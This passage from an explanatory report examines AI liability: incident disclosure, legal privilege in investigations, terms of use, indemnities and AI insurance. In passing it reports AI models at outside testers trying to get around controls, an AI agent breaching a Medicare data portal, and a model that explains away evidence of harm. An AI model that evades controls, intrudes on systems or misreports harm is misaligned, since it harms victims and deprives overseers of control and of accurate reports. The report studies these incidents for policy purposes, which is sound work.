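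Anthropic's revised explanation was worse for the company than the original because it cited a fault in the model's training, which is the developer's responsibility, instead of an open connection, which was partly Irregular's. Anthropic wrote that it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", an engineering practice in which staff look for causes without punishing anyone, and that it would make repairs as if it alone were responsible. It had faced less legal pressure than OpenAI, since no state had brought a public nuisance claim against it by mid-November. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have published the same analysis if three victims had been suing it.

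OpenAI described two incidents involving its models at outside testers in August and attributed them to test configurations and controls combined with the models' growing abilities (OpenAI, 2026). A company that stops at that explanation will build stronger controls, which is useful, but it has less reason to ask why the model tried to get around the original ones.

### Publishing incidents and withholding them

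OpenAI's disclosure in July helped people outside OpenAI. It prompted Anthropic's search, and neither of the two victims Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. A developer gains little from helping others in this way. For example, if publishing an incident added $3 million to a developer's expected damages and penalties but saved other companies and their victims $10 million, everyone together would be $7 million better off. A developer that considered only its own costs would still stay silent.

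The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. He says it responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about some of them. OpenAI had published accounts of only about a third of the incidents it later admitted to the state. This gap does not prove concealment, because some of the remaining incidents may have been trivial and companies often dispute how much a subpoena requires them to hand over. A clearer failure concerns Australia. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal there in June 2026 and that the government did not hear of it until September.

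Bonta has good reason to want the missing accounts, but his suit also gives other developers' lawyers a reason to publish fewer incidents. A duty to report would solve this only if it covered the right events. In May, OpenAI (2026) cited California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act when explaining how its safety practices fit new legal requirements. The act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But under its main test, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so most of the known hacking by AI agents probably doesn't qualify.

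The best evidence that fear of lawsuits suppresses investigation comes from ordinary data breaches. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers and investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). After a breach, a lawyer often hires the technical investigators so that the company can claim legal privilege and keep their findings from plaintiffs. To protect that claim, lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements and limit which employees see the conclusions, and they sometimes avoid a written report. Cyber insurers often recommend or choose these lawyers, and then lack the information they need to learn which precautions work.

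A 2020 court decision strengthened the habit. A federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs an investigator's report on a breach that had exposed the data of about 100 million people. The bank had shared the report widely among its staff and others, which helped convince the court that the report had an ordinary business purpose. Lawyers could conclude that sharing a report more widely makes it harder to keep from plaintiffs.

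Interviews can't measure how many later breaches this secrecy causes, but the same behaviour would be very harmful in AI. Anthropic's second diagnosis depended on researchers sharing transcripts, rerunning models and writing down their findings, and a lawyer following the data-breach practice would have discouraged most of that.

One possible compromise is a rule from American aviation law. Plaintiffs suing for damages can use the facts collected by staff of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, but not the board's conclusions. A similar rule for AI would let investigators name a cause without giving plaintiffs a finding to use in court, while victims could still obtain logs and test results. However, the board is independent of the airlines. A developer that investigated itself could withhold awkward facts by labeling them conclusions,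 unless someone else classified them.

### Terms of use and promises to pay

OpenAI's standard consumer terms have limited its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is more. For someone paying $20 a month, that is $240, compared with the $100,000 injury in the running example. American courts are often reluctant to enforce such limits for serious injuries, and the limit does not bind people who never agreed to the terms. It probably mainly discourages small claims like the one against Air Canada.

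xAI has used its terms more aggressively. After St. Clair sued in New York, the company sued her in Texas, arguing that she had accepted terms requiring users to bring disputes there. A clause of this kind makes it more expensive to complain about a deepfake without making deepfakes any rarer.

Developers accept some losses by contract. In 2023, Microsoft promised to pay copyright judgments against business customers over the output of its AI assistants, provided the customers had left its filters on. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made similar promises. These generally do not cover claims over suicide, defamation or hacking. One reason may be that the developer chose the training data and would probably face the copyright suit anyway, but knows less about how a customer will treat a user in distress.

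Microsoft's condition can encourage both sides to take care, since the developer pays and the customer must keep the safeguard on. Anthropic's new rules for testing partners address precautions more directly, asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to commit to sealed environments, explicit limits and live monitoring. Specifying precautions in a contract can protect people outside it, which may not be true of only settling who reimburses whom.

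### Exclusions and new insurance

Insurers have started to remove AI risks from ordinary business policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. These clauses affect deployers most, because the typical buyer of general liability cover is a business such as a restaurant or law firm that runs a chatbot.

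An insurance exclusion for AI harms can make a deployer choose a safer model, because its own money is at risk. But if the deployer can't pay, victims can't collect from its insurer either, which gives them more reason to sue the developer.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI agent failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Thousands of deployers may rely on the same model, so a single fault could affect all of them on the same day. House fires rarely happen all at once, so an insurer can pay for one with the premiums from other houses.

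Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when a model performs worse than expected. Also in 2025, another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combined insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These companies test a system before they insure it. In the economic models, insurance encourages care only if insurers do this.

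However, average performance does not predict rare disasters well. A policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 percent. The model in the earlier example, which gives dangerous advice in 20 of 100,000 conversations, is 99.98 percent reliable by that measure. An insurer would need to test it specifically with distressed users to find the fault, and has a reason to pay for that testing only if its policy covers injuries caused by the advice.

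The largest developers can't buy nearly as much insurance as they might need. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books was five times the higher estimate of OpenAI's cover. A developer that pays claims from its own funds still has a reason to be careful, but no insurer inspects its work.

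Insurers can force improvements when a precaution is easy to check. After ransomware losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, many cyber insurers began to require a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, and refused to cover some customers that would not add one. An AI insurer could similarly require proof of a sealed test environment. It would have far more trouble judging whether a model explains away evidence of harm, since Anthropic missed that fault in its own testing before release and at first misread it even with the full transcripts.
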